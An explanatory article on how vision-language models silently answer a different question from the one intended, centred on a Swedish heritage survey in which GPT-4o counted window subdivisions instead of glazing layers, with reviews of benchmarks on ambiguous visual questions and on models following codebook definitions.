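# When vision-language models answer a different question from the one asked

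## What it means for a model to answer a different question

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a house, it can report the number of storeys, the material of the walls or the likely decade of construction. Researchers and public authorities have begun to collect such answers in large numbers. Some are wrong because the model missed or miscounted something in the picture. Others correctly, or almost correctly, answer a different question about the same picture.

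The question "how many panes?" can have two right answers for the same window. Suppose a window has double glazing, and bars divide its face into three rows of two. It has two glazing layers, which are sheets of glass lying one behind the other, and six subdivisions, which are the areas of glass between the bars. "Pane" can correctly mean either. The right answer is 2 for an energy adviser who wants to know how well the window keeps heat in, and 6 for a decorator who has to paint around every bar.

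The intended question is what the analyst wants to know, whether or not the prompt (the text sent to the model with the image) states it clearly. If the energy adviser sends a model a photograph of this window and the model answers 6, the answer fits a substituted question, which is how many subdivisions the window has.

The model cuts the image into small patches and converts them into visual tokens, each a list of numbers representing one patch. It also converts the words of the prompt into tokens. A language model takes the whole sequence, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) expresses this as a conditional probability, in effect p(answer | image, question). The "question" in that expression is the string of words in the prompt, not the question the user intended.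 The intended question can affect the answer only to the extent that the words, the image and the model's training indicate it.

Analysts often want one such answer for each of many thousands of images, and a zero-shot prompt, an instruction without worked examples or task-specific training, takes little work. In *Using street view images and visual LLMs to predict heritage values*, Johansson, Mangold and colleagues (2026) call this "a rather crude way of using AI" but give good reasons for it. Nobody has to spend time producing training data, the results are easier to explain to officials who know little statistics, and the experts' own tools, here the checklists that Swedish authorities use to assess heritage value, can go straight into the prompt. Johansson and colleagues also required the answers in JSON, a structured text format that a program can read, so each answer goes into a named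 field. Their model counted subdivisions where they wanted glazing layers, and a field for the number of panes accepts 6 subdivisions as readily as 2 layers. The number then goes into tables and averages, where a wrong count looks like any other measurement.

### The definition

Task substitution occurs when, over some set of images, a model's answers follow a different question better than the intended one, yet have a valid format for the intended question and give no sign of the change. A model that replied "I cannot make out the glazing layers, but there are six areas of glass between the bars" would also have answered a different question, but this does not count as task substitution because the reader would know and could discard the number.

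Some notation helps in describing what happens to a whole dataset. Let x be an image, q(x) the correct answer to the intended question about x, and q′(x) the correct answer to the substituted question. For the window above, q(x) = 2 and q′(x) = 6. The model's answer a(x) is then

a(x) = q(x) + e(x) for some images,

a(x) = q′(x) + e′(x) for the others,

where e(x) and e′(x) are ordinary errors of perception or counting. (If the answers are categories rather than numbers, read the plus sign loosely, as "give or take a mistake".) Which line applies depends on x. One photograph may show two sheets of glass clearly and another only the bars, so the same prompt can yield layers for one building and subdivisions for its neighbour. The analyst has a column of answers and no column that records which line produced each of them. The notation describes only the answers, and does not imply that the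 model somehow holds two questions and chooses between them.

Most of the harm comes from the switch depending on the image x. If the model always counted subdivisions, the column would be a decent measurement of subdivisions, and an analyst who noticed the wrong heading could rename it. When the model switches only for some images, the column as a whole measures neither quantity. For some images the switch doesn't change the answer. For example, a double-glazed window with one bar down the middle has q(x) = q′(x) = 2, so 2 is correct either way.

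### What one answer can show, and what many can

Suppose again that the intended question is how many glazing layers the window has, and that it has two layers and six subdivisions. An analyst might get replies such as these, shown with the most natural reading of each.

| Reply | Most natural reading |
|---|---|
| 6 | Substitution: a correct count of the subdivisions |
| 5 | Substitution plus a miscount: the model missed one subdivision |
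| 3 | A miscount of the intended quantity: the model took two layers for three |
| 2, for a photograph of a blank wall | An invented object: there is no window to describe |
| "The image does not show this" | Abstention: the model states that the image does not allow an answer |

Most of these readings have plausible alternatives. The reply 3 might be a count of the rows, which would answer another substituted question. The reply 5 might be a guess about the layers. Even the correct reply, 2, might not depend on the photograph, since double glazing is common and 2 is a sensible guess for a window that is hard to see. The reply 6 is the clearest evidence of which question the model answered, but only because hardly anyone makes windows with six layers. If the bars had divided this window into three areas, the answer to the substituted question would have been 3, and the analyst would probably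 have recorded triple glazing.

Several images can give better evidence than one of which question a model answered. For example, a model might be asked how many layers of glass there are in each of five double-glazed windows, which have 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 subdivisions. If it replies 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, its errors as counts of layers are 1, 0, 2, 3 and 6, a total of 12. As counts of subdivisions, the same replies are off by a total of 1. A model that was just bad at counting layers would have no obvious reason to make errors that grow with the number of subdivisions. The comparison only works with images for which the two questions have different answers, so windows with two layers and two subdivisions would not help, however many were used.

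Other researchers have made similar distinctions between kinds of error. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark in which models must diagnose the fault in a chain of reasoning about an image, has a category for "Question Comprehension Error", which includes misinterpreting the required target, and a separate one for errors of visual perception, such as misidentifying an object. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning about images, has a category for failures to understand the question, such as responding to an unrelated aspect of it, and separates these from answers in the wrong format. In both cases, whoever sorts the errors can use written reasoning, which an analyst with only a column of whole numbers doesn't have. Both categories also treat the fault as a misunderstanding, whereas a model that takes "pane" to mean a subdivision is using one of the word's ordinary senses.

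### Recognising the task and carrying it out

A model can fail by performing the wrong task or by performing the right one badly. Wang and Li (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. In their task, each image shows objects in two shapes and two colours, and the model must name the odd one out by either its shape (such as star) or its colour (such as grey). The model has to work out from the examples whether to name the shape or the colour.

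The dataset has 2,000 items, half about colour and half about shape. Wang and Li drew 500 of each at random as test questions and took the solved examples from the rest. They also wrote every item out as text, so that each problem has a version that doesn't require the model to interpret an image.

They tested two sizes each of two model families, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3. Without examples, accuracy was between 39% and 50% in both versions. This is consistent with a prompt that leaves the rule open, since a model that saw perfectly but chose between colour and shape at random would score 50%. With four examples, accuracy rose to 80–91% on text but only 64–79% on images. The gap between text and images ranged from 4 percentage points for the larger Qwen model to 25 for the smaller one.

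Wang and Li then sorted the errors by matching words. If the examples called for a colour and the model named a shape, they counted the error as false task recognition. If the model named the right kind of attribute but the wrong value, such as "square" instead of "star", they counted it as correct task recognition with an incorrect answer. Both kinds of error were more frequent with images than with text, so the images made it harder for the models both to recognise the task and to carry it out.

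The sorting works because colours and shapes have separate vocabularies, so Wang and Li could tell from one word which task the model performed, even if it performed it badly. In the window problem, glazing layers and subdivisions are both counted in small whole numbers, so telling which one the model counted takes a pattern of answers across images.

False task recognition is also a broader category than its name suggests. Wang and Li point out that it includes cases where the model never inferred the rule from the examples and cases where it inferred the rule but failed to apply it. They examined the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. Midway through the network, the answers in the examples drew mainly on the correct objects, even on items where the final reply was wrong. The position that produces the reply drew on the examples only in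 later layers, where the link between answers and objects had already weakened. Wang and Li conclude that the models form the rule but fail to apply it to the new image.

Their interventions support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. When they spread attention evenly over the images, accuracy with four examples fell to 52% or less in all four models, so attention to the right objects clearly matters. When they strengthened attention to the relevant parts of the examples, accuracy on the odd-one-out task rose by about one percentage point in three models and not at all in the fourth. If failure to carry the rule over were the main bottleneck, the gain might have been larger, although the intervention may just be weak.

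The distinction between recognising a task and executing it also applies to zero-shot prompts, but the error rates do not, because the examples in this experiment define the task. A zero-shot prompt has to define the task through its wording, and a word like "pane" can leave the task ambiguous.

### Attribute substitution in people

Psychologists described a similar behaviour in people long before vision-language models existed. In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed a model of intuitive judgement called attribute substitution, in which a person who has to assess one attribute (the target attribute) instead assesses a related one that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute). They wrote that people faced with a difficult question "often answer an easier one instead", usually without noticing.

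In his 2002 Nobel Prize lecture, Daniel Kahneman gave several examples of people answering a different question from the one asked. A person asked how many long-distance relationships end in their first year may in effect report how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind. Another example is a picture of two horses that are the same size on the page, in a scene that makes one look bigger. Viewers asked to judge the size on the page give answers that follow the horses' apparent size in three-dimensional space. They answer in the right units and are normally unaware that they have judged something else.

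The evidence for attribute substitution comes from patterns across answers, and the design of one experiment transfers almost directly to vision-language models. In 1973 Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants a personality sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., and a list of nine fields of study. One group ranked the fields by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how common each field was. A third group, of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. The experimenters had written the sketch to resemble students in the less popular fields, so resemblance and popularity were negatively correlated (−0.65). They also told the third group that the sketch was based on tests of dubious validity, which gave that group a statistical reason to judge likelihood by popularity. The group's likelihood rankings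 instead followed resemblance, with a correlation of 0.97. In the notation above, the popularity estimates were a stand-in for q, the resemblance rankings measured q′ directly, and the likelihood rankings matched q′.

Kahneman considered the objection that respondents might simply have understood the question differently. He accepted that this may sometimes happen, as when people take a question about which team will probably win a basketball game to be about which team is stronger. But he thought it generally implausible, because educated people can tell the size of a picture from the size of an object. On his account, they understand the question perfectly well but don't notice that they are answering another. The objection is much harder to dismiss when a vision-language model responds to a prompt containing the word "pane", because a count of subdivisions is a proper answer to the prompt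 as written.

Hazard (2019), in *Prereq*, points out in a blog post about the 2002 chapter that a mind that swaps a hard question for an easy one could easily give the same answer as a mind that applies a rule of thumb to the hard question. Hazard reads Kahneman and Frederick as saying only that people answer "as if" they had heard another question, not that they literally swap questions. Task substitution in a model should be read the same way.

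The human and machine cases share the same outward behaviour: a related quantity replaces the wanted one, on the right scale and without warning. The same method can detect both, but the explanation for the human errors does not carry over to models. Kahneman and Frederick attribute those errors to some attributes coming to mind easily and to slower, more deliberate thought checking answers too leniently. A model's reply of 6 is not evidence that the model contains a counterpart of either.

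A text-only experiment with GPT-5-mini comes closer to the human pattern but has the same limit. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the model answered survey questions as simulated respondents, each with a list of personal attributes. When the experimenters withheld the attribute that had contributed most to predicting the answers, the next-ranked attribute became the leading predictor for 13 of 15 survey outcomes. This shift resembles a person falling back on the next thing that comes to mind, but the survey questions stayed the same and only the evidence changed, and a ranking of predictors does not show how the model computed its answers.

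## The Swedish street-view study that counted window subdivisions

Johansson and colleagues published their window counts as a by-product of a search for buildings with heritage value. The search began with the EU's Energy Performance of Buildings Directive, which aims to make all buildings in the Union zero-emission by 2050. Each member state must write a national building renovation plan. Sweden's draft was due at the end of 2025 and the final plan is due on 31 December 2026, according to *Underlag till den nationella byggnadsrenoveringsplanen*, the contribution to the plan from Boverket, the national building authority.

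### Why the authorities wanted heritage data

Before the latest revision of the directive, governments could exempt officially protected buildings entirely when they set minimum energy requirements. Now they may only adapt the requirements to suit the building. In Riksantikvarieämbetet's *Remissvar över tre rapporter från Boverket* (2025), a formal response to the government, the Swedish National Heritage Board welcomed the change, because owners of exempt buildings might lose access to grants, green loans and insurance. (Riksantikvarieämbetet is the board's Swedish name.)

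An authority can only adapt the requirements for buildings it knows about, and Sweden has no complete register of buildings with heritage value. The national Database of Built Heritage has more than 80,000 entries but is complete only for the roughly 13,000 buildings with national protection, about 0.15% of the building stock. A second dataset, Räkna Q, lists buildings that local plans protect in 19 of the 21 counties. Energy certificates, which rate a building's energy use and suggest improvements, are also supposed to note heritage value. But when the Heritage Board and Boverket checked in 2023, more than half of the protected buildings they could identify had no such note.

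Researchers at RISE, a Swedish research institute, had discussed for years whether street-level photographs could supply missing information about buildings. According to RISE's *Can AI be used to future-proof built cultural heritage?*, they took the idea to the Heritage Board, hoping to find valuable buildings that existing databases had missed.

Glass conducts heat fairly well, and much of a double-glazed window's insulation comes from the still air or gas between its sheets. An official who knows the number of glazing layers can therefore estimate how much heat a window loses and whether improving it is worthwhile. Windows, including their glazing bars, also give an old building much of its character. Johansson and colleagues cite both insulation and character as reasons the number of panes matters. A count of subdivisions is of some use in a heritage survey, but it gives no information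 about insulation.

### From energy certificates to photographs

The team started with 272,174 buildings that had energy certificates, of which 178,545 were blocks of flats and 93,629 were non-residential. They linked these to the national property register, then to maps of building footprints and roads. Google Street View had images within 100 metres of 86.6% of the buildings. Most of the images dated from 2019 to 2024, and the team kept older ones because they preferred an old image to none.

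Next they had to choose camera positions. *Automated Building Heritage Assessment Using Street-Level Imagery* (Dabrock, Johansson and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of Stockholm, describes the method. A program splits each building's outline into wall segments and draws a line from the middle of each wall to the nearest point on a road. It discards a line if another building blocks it, if it is more than three degrees off perpendicular to the wall, or if it is too long. Where a wall has several valid lines, the program keeps the shortest. It then finds a real Street View camera position close to the calculated one and checks the line again.

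Johansson and colleagues first set the maximum length at 100 metres, then cut it to 50 metres to get better images. The full set therefore already excluded the most distant views.

The program also set the camera's tilt and zoom for every picture. It calculated the tilt from the distance to the building and the building's height, which it estimated at three metres per floor. It set the zoom from the distance and the width of the wall, so that wide and narrow façades would fill the frame to a similar extent.

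In the winter of 2024/25 the team sent the images to OpenAI's GPT-4o (version gpt-4o-2024-08-06). The numbers at each stage were as follows.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Buildings with energy certificates | 272,174 |
| Buildings with at least one usable image | 186,038 |
| Images sent to the model | 281,018 |
| Buildings left after a check on visibility | 179,538 |
| Energy certificates covering those buildings | 154,710 |

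(In one place the paper gives the number of queries as 281,081, apparently with the last two digits swapped.)

The study has more images than buildings because many buildings had several usable viewpoints. It has fewer certificates than buildings because one certificate can cover several buildings, in which case the building with the highest heritage score represented the whole certificate. The published window counts therefore describe a slightly more historic-looking set of buildings than the team photographed.

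### The prompt

The researchers first had language models rate each building's heritage value from 1 to 100. "Then we saw that the AI was taking shortcuts," Tim Johansson told RISE. Having the model sort buildings into high and low value also gave inconsistent results. The team therefore broke the judgement down into separate features, which they took from the authorities' checklists, a standard work on Swedish blocks of flats and discussions with heritage experts. They also used GPT to help formulate the questions. According to Dabrock and colleagues, most of this early work used a selection of buildings in Stockholm.

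The first version of Johansson and colleagues' paper, from January 2026, includes the full prompt in an appendix. It begins by giving the model the role of "a cultural heritage value expert" and the address of the building. Most of the rest is a list of 35 fields for the model to fill in, with the permitted values in square brackets. The nineteenth is the one that went wrong:

> window_avg_pane_number: Average number of panes per window. [1-]

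The range [1-] allows any number from 1 upwards. The prompt doesn't use the word "panes" anywhere else, or mention glazing layers, insulation or energy. The three fields before this one cover the share of the façade taken up by windows, their shape and their number. Since the field is for an average, the model returns one number for all the windows in the picture, which can't be traced back to a particular window.

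The prompt has two rules for pictures that show too little, and they are hard to reconcile for the pane field. Under the first, the model should return N/A if it cannot answer, for example because the roof is out of sight. Seven fields, on roofs, doors and window shape, list N/A among their permitted values, but the pane field does not. Under the second, the model should "assign a minimal score for numerical fields" if it has no evidence and no outside knowledge about the address.

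The lowest permitted value in the pane field is 1, so the model would return 1 if it applied the second rule to a window whose layers it could not make out. But 1 is also the correct answer for single glazing and the correct count of subdivisions for a window without bars. An analyst who finds a 1 in the column can't tell which of these three cases produced it.

The JSON reply could contain only the listed fields, so the model could not add that it had counted the areas between the bars. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not hallucinate!", but this does not protect against task substitution, because the subdivisions are in the picture.

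### What happened to the window question

Johansson and colleagues describe the error in only a few sentences. They write that in early tests, language models could identify the number of panes from reflections in the windows, without any examples. This is physically plausible because each sheet of glass produces its own reflections, so a bright object in front of a double-glazed window can appear twice, slightly displaced.

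In the full set of images, where the camera was farther from the buildings, GPT "instead interpreted the task to be the numbering of subdivisions with window bars", according to the paper. The paper describes this as one of the "misunderstandings that resulted from the prompt" and adds that language models have a limited ability to count objects.

This account gives two compatible explanations, the wording of the prompt and the distance of the camera. The wording could have allowed both readings, while distance removed the visual evidence needed for one of them. But the paper has no measurements to support the explanation about distance. It does not report how many images were in the early tests, how far away the cameras stood, how anyone established the true number of layers, or at what distance the answers changed. If the filter worked as described, even the "larger" distances were at most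 about 50 metres.

It isn't clear that the early tests and the full run used the same model, because the paper reports that "LLMs" passed the tests and that "OpenAI's GPT" made the error.

To show that distance was the cause, someone would have to photograph the same windows from several distances while keeping everything else the same, including the prompt and the model. Johansson and colleagues report no such comparison, so other differences between the early tests and the full run could account for the change. For instance, the full run covered all of Sweden, whereas much of the development work used buildings in Stockholm. If the early images happened to contain fewer windows with glazing bars, the model might have been counting subdivisions all along, and there would have been fewer chances to notice.

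The early success may also have been partly luck. If many of the test windows had the same number of subdivisions as layers, the model's answers would have looked right whichever it counted. This is speculation, but the published description of the tests doesn't rule it out.

A further complication is that the program zoomed in on distant façades, so a building 45 metres away need not look smaller in the picture than one 15 metres away, though it may well show less detail. "Distance" could therefore stand for several things, such as the level of detail in the original photograph, which the paper does not separate. Distance remains a reasonable explanation, but it is the authors' interpretation, not a measured cause.

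The authors also don't explain how they discovered the error. They probably noticed it from the model's answers, since 6 was a common answer for protected buildings and is an implausible number of layers. They report no corrected counts.

An outsider could run the missing comparison on new photographs, because the prompt is public and the paper links to a code repository with a module for trying out the method. Checking the original run would be harder, because confidentiality agreements protect the Swedish register data and the researchers can share it only for joint research projects.

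### Why the checks did not target this error

The researchers knew that the model could give confident but unfounded answers. Mikael Mangold told RISE that the AI "is very eloquent and often just guesses". Their main precaution was to collect numbers and categories instead of text. According to *Sammanfattning av Spår 3* (Andersson, 2026), RISE told a Heritage Board conference that single parameters and expert checklists had worked better than generated descriptions.

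A number is much easier to check against a register than a paragraph of fluent prose. Comparing the model's answers with the construction years and numbers of floors in the energy certificates exposed several errors, including two cases in which GPT had mistaken the Turning Torso tower in Malmö for a demolished building in front of it. But no central register in Sweden records the number of panes in windows, so the team couldn't check the model's pane counts this way.

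Dabrock and colleagues gave GPT a building's construction year but asked it to estimate the year from the image alone. Its answer differed from the real year in only 1 of 1,388 cases. Because the model made much larger errors when it was not given the year, they concluded that it had probably just repeated the number in the prompt. This too looks like task substitution, because the answers fit the question "which year is in the prompt?" better than the intended question about the image. Dabrock and colleagues could spot it because they knew the true years and had seen how badly the model did without them, but they had no comparable figures for windows.

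The team also screened the images for visibility. GPT scored each building from 1 to 100, and the team excluded those that scored below 50. The criteria included whether all floors and windows were in view, whether the building filled the frame, and whether cars, plants or scaffolding covered large parts of it. A photograph can meet all of these criteria and still be too coarse to show a second sheet of glass. The scores also came from the same model whose answers they were meant to filter.

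In December 2024 the researchers met experts from the Heritage Board and Uppsala University on Gotland, showed them façade images and asked which visible features added to or reduced a building's heritage value. The experts also reviewed ten buildings each in Visby, Nässjö, Gothenburg, Uppsala and Stockholm. They confirmed that every building they inspected had features that people now associate with heritage value.

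Most of these buildings had a heritage score of 50, the lowest that qualified for inclusion. This was a sensible place to look for buildings that the model had rated too highly, but, as Johansson and colleagues acknowledge, it could not show how many valuable buildings had scored too low. It also did not test the window counts. An expert could rightly confirm that an old façade deserved its score even if the pane field for that building was wrong.

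The error would also have been easy to overlook. The team had built a web map that displays each façade next to the features the model extracted, so a reviewer could have compared the pane counts with the pictures. But a heritage expert who saw a 6 beside an old window with six areas of glass would have had no reason to object, because 6 was the right answer to the question the expert would most naturally have in mind.

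### What the authorities did with the results

The Heritage Board first selected three groups of buildings without a model: those with national protection, those in Räkna Q, and old buildings. It counted buildings as old if they dated from before 1920 or had the construction year 1929, which the registers give to buildings of uncertain age. The board then added buildings with a heritage score of 50 or more. Its experts considered this threshold suitable partly because it added only 1–2% of the building stock.

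This last group had 5.0 million square metres of heated floor area, out of 490 million in the whole dataset. All four groups together had about 50 million, which fits Riksantikvarieämbetet's preliminary estimate that about 10% of Sweden's building stock has heritage value in the directive's sense. Most of that 10% came from registers and building ages, and the model contributed about one percentage point.

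The Heritage Board used the project's results in its June 2025 response to the government. Citing the Swedish-language project report, *Aspekter av kulturvärden*, it compared buildings with heritage value to the energy standards that Boverket was considering. Non-residential buildings with heritage value were less likely than other non-residential buildings to fall short of the standards, but blocks of flats with heritage value were more likely to do so than other blocks, and were clearly over-represented in the worst-performing 16%. The board concluded that blocks of flats needed separate attention in the renovation plan and in guidance for decision-makers.

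Johansson and colleagues report no official use of the window counts on their own. The counts could still have had an indirect effect, because the earlier parts of a model's reply influence the later ones. If GPT filled in the fields in the order of the prompt, it wrote the pane count before the scores for cultural, aesthetic and social value near the end. None of the 35 fields is called "heritage value", and the paper does not identify which one supplied the score. Nobody has tested whether writing 6 instead of 2 would change a later score, and the effect may well be negligible.

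The Heritage Board's plans could have given the window counts a more direct role. In January 2026 the board intended to show the predicted building features in the map tool, along with handbooks, to the municipal planners who issue building permits and the energy experts who issue certificates. Johansson and colleagues stress that users would have to verify the features with the handbooks. Andersson also reports a need for training and support to prevent misuse, since many municipalities have no heritage specialist.

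Dabrock and colleagues recommend giving such users categories instead of generated text, because laypeople can judge much more easily whether a category is valid. Their argument is reasonable for a roof shape or a façade material, but weaker for the pane field, because users could check the wrong quantity when they look at the façade. An energy expert might read "6 panes", see six areas of glass in the photograph and accept the number, without learning whether the window has one layer of glass or three.

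## How an ambiguous word lets the model choose the question

The energy expert's mistake is easy to make because in ordinary English "pane" can mean a layer of glass, as in "double-pane window," or a section of a divided window, as in "six-pane window." A "three-pane window" could be triple-glazed or divided into three.

Researchers who study façades use "pane" to mean either a layer of glass or a subdivision of a window. Johansson and colleagues write that the number of panes has "high relevance for the insulation properties of windows", which makes sense only for layers. In *Generalist vs. Specialist Vision Models for Building Attributes*, Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa (2026) asked models to count windows and added the rule that "a window with several panes counts once". Here "panes" must mean subdivisions, because a model might well count six areas of glass as six windows, but nobody would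 count the second sheet of a double-glazed window as another window.

### Two views of the Swedish error

On one view, the model missed the evident purpose of the question. The Swedish survey served an energy directive, and a sensible assistant would have realised that such a survey needs information about layers. On the other view, the model answered the question as written, and the fault lay in the missing definition.

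The prompt fits the second view better, because it never mentions the energy survey. The permitted range also has no upper limit, whereas a field for counting layers could sensibly have stopped at 3 or 4. A human surveyor given the same form would probably have counted the areas between the bars.

*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes this situation in language models that sort texts into categories. It calls a procedure "definitionally opaque" when the model gets only the name of the thing to be measured and "supplies whatever content it already associates with that name". The researcher then cannot tell what the model measured.

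But if models really did identify layers in the early tests, the missing definition cannot be the whole explanation, because the wording alone should have led them to count subdivisions there too. The early success is as much a problem for the first view, since a model that couldn't recognize the purpose of the question should have failed in those tests as well.

The most plausible explanation is still that the words allowed both readings and the images led the model to favor one. This assumes that the early tests used the same wording, which the paper does not establish.

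The two views also imply different fixes. If the model ignores purposes it could have inferred, adding one sentence to the prompt, such as "we need this to estimate heat loss", might be enough. If it lacks a definition, the prompt has to include one. Running the same photographs with each addition would show which helps more, but Johansson and colleagues report no such test.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

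"Pane" is ambiguous in its meaning. Questions about images can be ambiguous in other ways too, and the remedies differ.

| What is ambiguous | Words | Picture | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a word | "How many panes does this window have?" | A double-glazed window with six areas of glass between its bars | 2 layers, or 6 subdivisions |
| The object referred to | "What color is the kite?" | Several kites of different colours | The colour of any one of them |
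| The structure of the sentence | "A horse and a bird flying" | A horse on the ground and a bird in the air | Both animals fly, or only the bird does |
| What counts as one unit | "How many windows are there?" | A bay with three glazed sections in one frame | 1 window, or 3 |

The picture of the horse resolves the ambiguity, because the horse is plainly on the ground. The picture of the kites instead creates the ambiguity, because the question would be clear if there were only one kite. Using the plural, "What color are the kites?", would make the question clear. The same change can't help with "panes", which is already plural.

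Defining the word may also leave it unclear what to count. Suppose the analyst replaces "panes" with "sheets of glass". An old window with two sets of sashes, one behind the other, and six areas of glass in each has 12 separate sheets. The new wording removes the reading that gives 6 and introduces one that gives 12.

### Whether models notice, ask or silently choose

Four recent benchmarks cover parts of this problem. Much of the difference in their results comes from how much help each one gives the model.

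In *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2025) collected 5,500 questions about images for a dataset called VQ-FocusAmbiguity. Of these, 2,437 could refer to more than one region of the image. They gave four models a definition of this ambiguity and asked them to label each question "ambiguous" or "unambiguous". GPT-4o did best, labelling 69.6% correctly when the prompt also told it to think step by step. Labelling every question unambiguous would have scored about 56%. The other three models' best scores ranged from 56.7% to 65.5%, and one of them, Molmo-7B, called almost every question ambiguous under the simplest instructions.

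ClearVQA tests whether a model asks the user what an ambiguous question means. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, took clear questions with known answers and had GPT-4 make them ambiguous, so they knew the intended meaning of each one. Twelve volunteers then selected the test questions that were ambiguous in a realistic way. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of clear questions and told the models to ask for clarification if a question seemed ambiguous. GPT-4o asked about 44% of the ambiguous questions and the older GPT-4V about 33%. Of GPT-4o's requests for clarification, 29% were about clear questions.

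In the main test of AQUA, the model gets no hint that a question may be ambiguous. Jang and Kim (2026), in *AQUA*, built a test set of 3,600 questions, with 900 at each of four levels:

- Level 0 questions are clear.
- Level 1 questions use a vague word such as "this" for the one obvious object.
- Level 2 questions have two or three plausible targets, and the model should cover them all.
- Level 3 questions have many plausible targets, and the model should ask which one the user means.

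GPT-5 chose the intended strategy for 3 of the 900 questions at level 2 and 7 of the 900 at level 3. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it for 40 and 8, respectively. Yet 98.4% of GPT-5's answers across all levels were faithful to the image. In the typical failure, the model picked one object without saying so and described it correctly. The Swedish model may similarly have counted the subdivisions correctly.

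GPT-5's overall score of 22.9% understates how well it did. The scoring treats levels 0 and 1 as separate strategies, although the model should answer directly in both cases, and GPT-5 scored under 1% at level 1. The intended strategies at levels 2 and 3 are also debatable. When Jang and Kim asked people which strategy they would choose, the majority agreed with the benchmark on only 32 of 50 questions at each of these levels, though that is still far more often than GPT-5 did.

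Describing the strategies in the prompt helped some models much more than others. At level 3, it raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, from 1% to 46%, but raised GPT-5's only to 5%.

*LaViSA* (Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino, 2026) gives the model the most help, because the possible readings are already written out. It contains 700 ambiguous sentences with two or three readings each, and one generated image for each of the 1,503 readings. The model sees the sentence, one image and the possible readings, and selects the reading that fits the image. GPT-5.2 was right 83.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 88.9%. Two people who matched the images to the readings, without seeing the ambiguous sentences, agreed with the intended answer 92.9% of the time.

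Lee and colleagues also used a stricter score, which counts a sentence only if the model chooses correctly for all of its images. This shows whether the model changes its reading when the picture changes. On this score, GPT-5.2 fell to 67.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 77.7%. Some of the errors Lee and colleagues examined involved prominent but irrelevant objects. In one, a Qwen model treated a pen tucked into a girl's clothing as one she was holding.

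The results suggest that models are much better at choosing between readings of a question than at detecting that it has more than one. The benchmarks use different models and questions, so the scores are not directly comparable, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash already have successors. But the Swedish prompt included neither a list of readings nor a warning that there was more than one, which makes it closest to the AQUA condition in which models did worst.

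### What training changes

Jang and Kim trained small open models on a separate set of 3,600 examples. They first showed the models good responses, then rewarded them for choosing the right strategy and penalized them for factual errors. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score at level 3 rose from under 1% to 86%, and its answers were about as faithful to the images as before. Its level 3 score was about the same on images from another collection.

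Jian and colleagues trained LLaVA, another open model, to ask clarifying questions. After training, the larger version asked for clarification on 54% of the ambiguous questions, and only 6% of its requests concerned clear ones. Its accuracy score on ambiguous questions was 37.9 when it could ask and 31.6 when it had to answer directly. On 400 ambiguous questions written by people, it asked only 41% of the time, perhaps because they included kinds of ambiguity missing from its training data.

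Training of this kind would not have solved the Swedish problem by itself. The model could fill in only the listed fields, and nobody was available to answer questions about any of the 281,018 images, so any clarifying question had to come before the run. Johansson and colleagues had GPT help formulate the questions, but "pane" remained ambiguous.

None of the four benchmarks seriously tests word meaning either. ClearVQA covers unclear references, vague intentions and spelling mistakes. AQUA covers which object the user means, and LaViSA covers sentence structure, pronouns and omitted words. Chen and colleagues come closest. They classified the causes of ambiguity in 265 of their questions and found that 92.5% involved several candidate objects. The rest had a few rare causes, including ambiguous words such as "picture" in "What is in the picture?", which can mean the whole image or a painting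 in it.

We therefore don't know how well models notice double meanings. They might do better than they do with kites, because the two senses of "pane" are common knowledge and a model can find them without inspecting the image. But nothing in the image draws attention to the second sense, so they might also do worse.

### Why a definition may still fail

The obvious remedy is to define "pane" in the prompt. Political scientists have tried something similar with codebooks, documents that define each category and explain how to assign texts to it. They need precise definitions because they often don't mean a word in its ordinary sense. For example, one project counts a rally supporting a politician as a protest, while another excludes it.

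Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested whether language models follow such definitions or fall back on the ordinary meaning of the label. They used three codebooks, on protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos, and four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They devised seven tests:

1. Does the model return only labels that are in the codebook?
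2. Given a definition copied word for word from the codebook, does it return the right label?
3. Can it label the codebook's own examples?
4. Do its answers stay the same when the categories come in a different order?
5. Does it obey an arbitrary exclusion?
6. Can it still classify texts when the labels are uninformative, such as LABEL_1?
7. Can it follow the definitions when the experimenters have swapped the labels?

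For the fifth test, Halterman and Keith added a note to the codebook saying that a category does not apply if the text discusses an elephant. They also inserted a sentence about supporting elephants into the text. The model should reject the label only when both additions are present. To pass, it had to answer correctly for all four pairings of the original or altered codebook with the original or altered text.

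Three of the four models did well on the first three tests, so they could find the definitions in the prompt. All four were sensitive to the order of the categories. Halterman and Keith ran the last three tests on two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B. Both did poorly on the elephant test. They also became less accurate when the labels were uninformative or swapped, because they had been relying partly on the names of the categories.

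Mistral-7B assigned a passage on education funding to a category for support of welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. It also labeled an event a rally when the text contained the word "rally", even though the event met the definition of a demonstration.

Definitions can still help. Halterman and Keith rewrote the codebooks so that each category had a label, a one-sentence definition, notes on what to include and exclude and, where available, positive and negative examples. For US protests, this raised Mistral-7B's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) from 0.51 to 0.65. The manifestos, which had 142 categories, showed no clear gain. When the researchers removed parts of the codebook on Pakistan, accuracy generally fell, but a bare label did better than a label with only its definition. Further training on about 21,000 human-labelled texts helped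 much more, raising Mistral-7B's score on that codebook from 0.53 to 0.82.

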